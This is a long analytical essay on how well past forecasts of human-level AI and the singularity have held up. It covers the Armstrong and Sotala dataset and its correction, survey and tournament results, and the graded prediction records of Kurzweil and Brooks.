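The best-known study is by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. Only 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year:

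- For a range, he took the midpoint.
- If a forecaster named a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's answer.
- If someone dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unadjusted.

Vague statements required judgement. "Within thirty years", written in 2000, gives 2030 if it is a deadline and 2015 if it is a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. But 34 of the 95 were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to refute during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the evidence that forecasters prefer such dates weak. They published in 2012, when 2037 was 25 years away, at the far end of this range.

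They also distrusted the dates for theoretical reasons. AI forecasters get almost no feedback on their predictions, and if AI needs new insights as well as faster computers, predicting when it will arrive is as hard as predicting when a famous mathematical conjecture will be proved.

### A misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from a mistake. The public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, where 62 entries were labelled "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date, instead of relying on intuition, could therefore count as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala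 (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title, and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' fields:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
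| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although the samples are very small. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, as they were in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The difference does not show which group forecasts better, because most of the predicted dates have not arrived.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough revision. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart, and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. It also replaced Armstrong's single date for each prediction with two: the last year in which the forecaster's statement implies that AI probably won't exist, and the first in which it implies that AI probably will. The medians were 2033 and 2037, respectively.

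The dataset is therefore another possible source for the 2037 date, although it has no matching date for the singularity. The 2037 figure is a poor forecast because it pools predictions made over more than half a century. The median was 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for later ones. Most of the forecasters also came from a few small groups. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a date in public also tend to name one about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys, probably because those with exciting views are keener to publish them.

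Armstrong and Sotala had also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the whole set, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a flaw in this inference. Suppose three people make forecasts in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and each time one expects AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, six of the nine forecasts have failed. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts, even though forecasters' habits never changed. So if the failures do resemble the whole set, forecasters' habits probably have changed.

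Comparing predictions by when people made them avoids this problem. Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. The six from before 1980 were more optimistic. All of them expected AI in less than the median wait of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

### Simon's and Good's failed dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the most quoted early forecast when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser adds that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in flexible manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services, so he did not expect everyone to lose their jobs. The forecast was still wrong, because machines were not technically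 capable of all human work by either date.

Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years later.

I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, revised his dates several times:

| Year made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, if anyone builds one within a century | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972–1989) |
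| 1962 | Explosive growth in science, driven by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by the end of the century |
| 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Good allowed for error, but not enough. The latest of his ranges ended in 2004.

Some reports of early AI hype are less reliable than they look. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

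Few early AI scientists published a date, and those who doubted rapid progress had less reason to publish one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought it would be a long time before machines became more intelligent than people, if they ever did. The database contains only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The claim that experts have always thought human-level AI was close is therefore based on the views of rather few people.

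### Forecasts and the forecaster's lifetime

Another common suspicion is that people expect the singularity just in time to save them from death. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the years in which people expected to upload their minds to computers with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. But Maes did not keep the data, so nobody can check how she chose the people or how close the matches were.

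Kelly collected singularity forecasts and found that about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100. Under this generous assumption, Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would live to see his forecast date of 2045, at 97. Half is weak support for a law that is meant to hold for "most" favourable predictions, especially since a young person who expects anything within fifty years will usually satisfy it.

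Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people expect AI to arrive at the very end of their lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) gave a date within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second test. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so age and predicted wait would be strongly negatively correlated. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

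The strict claim therefore seems false for human-level AI. It could still be true of mind uploading or the singularity, where the hope of escaping death gives people a stronger motive. The only evidence for those two is Maes's lost data and Kelly's informal count.

### Survey milestones

Researchers can grade forecasts of narrower tasks sooner. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median forecast dates with what had happened by 2023. The table gives a selection.

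| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved by 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
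| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds*, a video game | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | No |
| Match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | No |

The 2016 forecasts did well. Alexander counted six tasks that AI achieved earlier than expected and six that it achieved later or that were overdue. His full table seems to show eight in the late group, but even that would not be a strong bias.

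The 2022 forecasts look much worse, because all nine of the tasks he counted as achieved came before their median forecast dates. The comparison is not entirely fair, because none of the 2022 median dates was earlier than 2024, so a grader in 2023 could find early arrivals but no late ones. AI had also achieved several of the 32 tasks before the survey, and respondents may have assumed that they were being asked only about tasks it had not yet achieved.

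The best evidence comes from five tasks that ChatGPT could do when OpenAI released it three months after the survey. Respondents had expected AI to need between four and ten years before it could do them. These were large errors, but one product revealed all five, so they are closer to one error than to five independent ones.

Alexander suspects that luck contributed to the good results from 2016. Someone who says "about six years" whenever a task sounds moderately hard will forecast 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI manages the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although the method was the same. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had simply given the same number of years each time, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

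By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 dates from 2016 will have passed, so the forecasts can be tested more fully. If they were well calibrated, AI should have done about 14 of the 28 tasks on time. Alexander's table lists eight as done on time and eight as late, so AI would have to do about six of the remaining twelve on time. Those twelve include translating as well as a fluent amateur, assembling any Lego set and beating the best runners over five kilometres, so reaching six would depend partly on robotics.

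The 2016 forecasts for mathematics already look far too late. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. The Putnam is a different contest, but the forecast that AI would match its best competitors in 2051 is no longer believable.

### Tournament scores

The XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, had 169 participants, all superforecasters or experts in a relevant field. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to what happened in AI.

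| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more severely. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of roughly 65. That would strongly favour the experts if the outcomes were independent, but better language models probably contributed to all four, so the experts' real advantage is smaller.

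The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as was actually removed. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and these climate technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

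Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the rule. Many questions were about things that change slowly, which favours such a rule. Even so, the result weakens the case for rejecting an AI trend purely on the judgement of good forecasters.

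Forecasters also had trouble predicting AI progress in another scored experiment, which Sarma and colleagues describe. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI systems' test scores between 2021 and 2023. The systems scored far higher on tests such as MATH than most forecasters had thought likely. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

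Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the crowd's forecasts with a formula that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. The crowd beat the formula both overall and on AI questions, but its advantage on AI questions was only about 70% as large as its overall advantage. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

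### How both patterns can hold

General AI requires many abilities at once, so its date depends on the last of them to arrive. Suppose it needs ten, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance of existing by 2037. If she is right and the ten are independent, the chance that all of them exist by then is only about 0.1%. If progress is much faster than she expects and the true chance for each is 90%, the chance for all ten is still only about 35%. She could therefore be too pessimistic about almost every ability and still be too optimistic about general AI. Real abilities are not independent, because the same advance often improves several, so the effect is weaker than in this example.

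The errors also come from different people. Simon and Good volunteered their dates, whereas AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute recruited respondents who might never have published a forecast. People who volunteer forecasts still seem to lean towards optimism. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review, found that most of the predictions it had collected about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025, overestimated progress. Its writer notes that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect striking results. So even in recent years, AI has not always progressed faster than people expected.

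Experience may also have made forecasters more cautious. Muehlhauser found that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had learned to guard against promising too much. That caution would have made their forecasts more accurate while progress was slow, but it would also have made them late to notice when progress sped up.

A companion study, Muehlhauser (2016), suggests a habit that could make some forecasts too early and others too late. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may guess 10 to 50 years, because a sooner date seems to require a clear plan and a later one seems to require a specific obstacle. That guess would have been too early for general AI if made in 1960, and too late for AI essay-writing if made in 2022.

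### What this means for 2037

The failure of past forecasts gives little reason to prefer a date much later than 2037. Every forecast for a year before 2037, including Simon's, will have been wrong whether general AI arrives in 2037 or 2137, so counting failures cannot show how much longer it will take. The failures do show that well-informed people have been confident and wrong, which is a good reason to put a wide range around 2037.

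The recent surprises are a reason not to add decades to a forecast merely because AI used to fall short of expectations. They are weaker evidence that general AI will arrive before 2037, because most of them come from tests and written tasks, and general AI requires more than doing well on these.

Even in 2037, whether general AI has arrived will be a poor test of a forecast with that median date. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave general AI a 50% chance by 2037 will score 0.25 whether or not it has arrived. One who gave it 20% will score 0.64 if it has arrived and 0.04 if it has not. One forecaster can therefore score better than another, but the result cannot show that 50% was the right probability.

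Some of the XPT's forecasts can be checked sooner. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports how likely participants thought it was that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The median was 9% among the five AI experts who answered and 1% among superforecasters. If Bostrom does affirm it, the experts will have given that outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he does not, the two groups will differ little in accuracy, because the experts will have given that outcome 91% and the superforecasters 99%.

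The participants also forecast when a system would be able to pass four tests similar to those on Metaculus. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the median of all the experts was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. A system that appeared in 2037 would fall within both ranges. Readers also cannot yet use the groups' short-term records to choose between them, because accuracy on the XPT questions with known answers had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI.

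## Graded records of individual forecasters

Readers often accept a forecast date because they trust the forecaster, and two forecasters have published enough dated predictions to test that trust. Kurzweil, an optimist, has received scores from 7% to 86%. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, grades himself every year and thinks he has been slightly too optimistic.

### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010, his *How My Predictions Are Faring* reviewed all 147 of the book's predictions for 2009. His business partner Peter Diamandis reported that 115 had proved correct and another 12 were only a year or two off. Together, these 127 predictions make up 86% of the total.

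Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed 95 AI dates with Sotala, asked other people to do the grading. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the same predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, allowing each until 2011 to come true. He later repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports those results.

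| Grader | Predictions | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | For 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% |
| Dan Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

The highest and lowest scores come from different lists. Diamandis quoted Kurzweil's result for 2009 but cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as support. The programmer Dan Luu graded an archived copy of that list and got 7%. The gap between 86% and 42% is harder to explain, because both figures are for 2009.

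Part of that gap comes from how graders count predictions. Kurzweil himself has used two totals for 2009, once claiming 102 correct predictions out of 108. His book predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel, then added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who counts these as two predictions finds one false and one true, a score of 50%, while a grader who counts them as one marks it false.

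Graders also differ on how to score predictions that are partly right. If each prediction has four independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of the parts will come true but only about 24% of the complete predictions. One reader who required every part to be right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%, whereas Armstrong had found 50% in an early sample.

### "Exists", "is common" and "has replaced"

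The largest differences come from what graders accept as success. The table applies three possible tests to three of Kurzweil's predictions.

| Prediction | Does it exist? | Is it common? | Has it replaced the alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable computers without keyboards, 2009 | Yes | Yes, if phones count | Not among laptops |
| Electronic memory in place of spinning disks, 2019 | Yes | Yes | No |
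| Virtual touch that feels real all over the body, 2019 | Only crudely | No | No |

Kurzweil's wording usually shows which test to apply. He wrote that "most" portable computers would lack keyboards, that electronic devices would have "fully replaced" spinning disks, and that virtual touch would be "widely available and fully convincing". The first prediction is true only if phones count as portable computers, and the other two are false. Even so, Armstrong's volunteers disagreed about the disks almost as much as about any other prediction for 2019, presumably because some gave credit for partial replacement.

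Kurzweil judged his own record more generously. He had predicted that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. In a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, he argued that a chip with several processing cores contains several computers, so the prediction would soon come true and was arguably true already. Few people would count a phone with an eight-core chip as eight computers.

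Graders can also be wrong about the facts. Some of Armstrong's volunteers may not have known how widespread a technology was, and Kurzweil may have overestimated it. One reader suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's defence of each prediction to see whether they changed their minds, which would help separate factual errors from disagreements about wording.

None of these scores has a proper baseline. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance, but nobody has worked out what chance would be. Some of the predictions were easy, such as that engineers would not yet consider nanotechnology practical, and others were ambitious, such as that idle computers on the internet would form virtual supercomputers. A better test would have been to ask other people in 1999 which of the predictions they believed, then compare their accuracy with Kurzweil's.

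### Late or wrong?

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. He has less reason than most forecasters to dismiss such a delay. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he began studying technological trends because he thought businesses often failed by launching the right product at the wrong time.

The type of delay affects how to read Kurzweil's later dates. If he is always ten years early, his 2005 forecasts of human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045 become 2039 and 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they become 2053 and 2085. One fairly sympathetic reader of the 2019 results gave the first pattern a 15% chance and the second 25%, and so thought that probably neither would hold.

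Another reader thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation. This is only one person's impression, but if it is right, his record supports his date for human-level AI better than his dates for longevity or nanorobots.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil has staked money on one of his predictions. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) explains that the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet and that the proceeds go to a charity the winner chooses.

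The test is much harder than a short chat. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours each. The computer must fool at least two judges and do well when the judges rank all four candidates by how human they seemed. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes a rule that a full session must include at least three such trials.

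Language models have already passed shorter tests. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a language model at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, the judges took it, rather than the person, for the human 73% of the time.

This does not settle the bet, because the bet's two-hour test is 24 times as long as a five-minute one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being identified as a machine in any five minutes. It would pass a five-minute test 90% of the time, but a two-hour test only about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴). Real judges might notice the signs early or never, so the true figure could be very different. The bet also requires the foundation's own test, so an outside experiment cannot decide it.

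Kurzweil has been strict about claims that would help him win. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil published a conversation with it to show its weaknesses, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

In September 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed an 85% chance that a machine would pass the bet's test in time. Traders on Manifold gave a 60% chance that the foundation would declare Kurzweil the winner. They may have allowed for the chance that nobody organises the test before the deadline.

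A win would support Kurzweil's date but not all of his reasoning. In a passage from his 2005 book, quoted by AI Impacts, he treats passing the Turing test as a sign of intelligence "indistinguishable from that of biological humans", but a machine could imitate a person for two hours and still be unable to run a laboratory for a month.

### Vinge's window

In 1993, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, so the first half of the forecast was right. The second half cannot be proved wrong before the end of 2030.

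He gave no probabilities, so any estimate of what his forecast implies today is rough. If "surprised" meant a 10% chance that it would arrive before 2005 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2030, the other 80% could be spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. In October 2026, about 13 percentage points of that 80% are left, plus the 10 for after 2030. Someone who had kept these beliefs since 1993 would now give about a 57% chance (13/23) that it arrives by the end of 2030.

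Vinge's deadline therefore still looks possible. The latest Metaculus medians roughly agree with it, but the LEAP experts' dates are much later. If the deadline passes without a greater-than-human intelligence, Vinge's forecast will clearly have failed, because he named a year after which he would be surprised. Kurzweil has given no such cutoff for his 2045 forecast, so his supporters could call a singularity in 2060 a near miss.

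### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks has built robots since the 1980s and co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He gave each event an earliest year, a latest year, or both. He labelled some events "not in my lifetime", meaning after the start of 2050.

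He judged how soon a technology would arrive by how much of it already existed. Makers of electric cars could reuse a century of work on brakes, seats and steering, so he expected them to succeed fairly soon. The hyperloop, which would carry passengers in capsules through long tubes, needed new solutions for almost everything, so he ruled out a commercial service before 2050. He also expected people to adopt new technology slowly. Engineers had defined a new addressing system for the internet by 1996, but at the end of 2017 only between 2% and 20% of most kinds of traffic used it.

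The results below come from Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and a later update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Event | Brooks's date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's "next big thing" after deep learning | 2023–2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 |
| Conversational agent with long-term memory and no repetitive habits | In use in 2025 | Too optimistic, by his own grading |
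| Electric cars reach 30% of American car sales | 2027 or later | Right: under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest American cities | 2028 or later | Almost certainly right |
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within part of a major American city | 2032 or later | Disputed |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | 2022–2026 | Wrong: both companies have paused flights |

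Brooks answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he foresaw language models. In 2018 he wrote that the next big thing would build on already published work. He was right, because Google researchers had described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017. But he admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be and that he was lucky with the date. At the start of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he still thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

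The disputed taxi prediction raises the same problem as Kurzweil's dozen computers. At the start of 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo's taxi service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he had predicted for 2032 or later. He refuses to count it because people in a control room sometimes help the cars, and he has added a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases. But he now accepts taxis that get remote help for his prediction about 50 cities. That change makes the 50-city prediction harder for him to get right, so he isn't simply bending the rules in his favour. If he also accepted remote help for the 2032 prediction, though, it would probably be a miss.

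His strictness also lowers his score. He marked the prediction of a conversational agent as too optimistic, on the grounds that language models have no lasting memory beyond the text they are given. Since 2024 ChatGPT has been able to store facts from one conversation and use them in another, so a more lenient grader might give him at least partial credit.

Brooks also has an advantage over Kurzweil because most of his predictions say that something will not happen before a certain year, and these succeed if it never happens. In his latest update he judged seven predictions before their dates had passed. Six set an earliest year, and he marked them all correct. The seventh, about the tourist flights, set a latest year and was wrong. A sceptic who said "not within ten years" about twenty fashionable technologies would be right 85% of the time if three of them arrived in that time.

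Beating other forecasters is therefore better evidence of skill. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by January 2026, and by his grading none had come true. He had been much more cautious at the time, and many of his readers thought him too pessimistic.

### What the better records had in common

Luu compared Kurzweil with other forecasters to try to find out which habits make forecasts accurate. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% for accuracy and the futurist Patrick Dixon at 10%. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%. Luu found that the worse forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. The better ones mostly had detailed knowledge and learned from their mistakes.

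Luu took the futurists from a Wikipedia list but chose the successful forecasters from memory, so he may have picked people who already fitted his explanation. Caplan's perfect score is also due in large part to caution, because he mostly bets against other people's unlikely claims. The comparison suggests useful habits but cannot show how much each one matters.

Kurzweil's forecast about computer chips is a clearer example of what expertise can add. Around 2001 he projected that computing power would grow faster than exponentially, relying on the shape of the growth curve without asking what was producing it. Luu, who followed the industry's plans at the time, says engineers widely expected that burst of growth to be temporary, and that lecturers even taught this to undergraduates.

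Brooks seems to know where his expertise ends. In 2018 he nearly predicted that Bitcoin, then worth about $13,000, would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew too little about the market. He was less reliable on space travel, which is further from his own field. He did not predict how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, and he was surprised when launches grew from 46 to 582 in eight years.

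Kurzweil's score also fell with distance in time, from 42% at ten years to 24% at twenty. Both sets of predictions, for 2009 and 2019, came from the same book, and Armstrong's volunteers graded them on the same scale. The later set may have been more ambitious, so the extra decade need not explain the whole fall. But his 2045 date was forty years away when he published it in 2005, twice as far as any prediction in these tests.

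Publishing mistakes is useful only if the forecaster then changes something. Brooks reviews his errors every year, but his newer predictions are less precise than his old ones. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in everyday use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He gives no measure of "pathetic", so a critic could dispute his grade as easily as Kurzweil's. Kurzweil has changed his longevity date several times but kept the method that produced it.

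### From gadgets to a singularity

A good record of predicting gadgets would be weak evidence for a forecaster's singularity date, even if every grader agreed on that record. As computing gets cheaper, machines could begin to improve themselves and bring about a singularity in 2045, or research could become too difficult and progress could stay gradual. Phones, translation software and electronic memory would appear at about the same time in either case, so correct predictions about them cannot show which outcome to expect.

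Many of Kurzweil's predictions also depend on chips continuing to get faster, so counting each one as separate evidence overstates how much they confirm. They support his view that computing would improve for decades and change everyday life, which was less obvious in 1999 than it is now.

Brooks's record has the same limit. He predicted that before 2050 no robot would understand its own existence, or that of humans, as well as a six-year-old understands humans. His successful predictions about electric cars and taxis show that he is good at judging how slowly engineers solve practical problems and customers adopt the results. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would avoid many of those delays, so his record is better evidence about when robots will look after elderly people than about when an intelligence explosion could begin.
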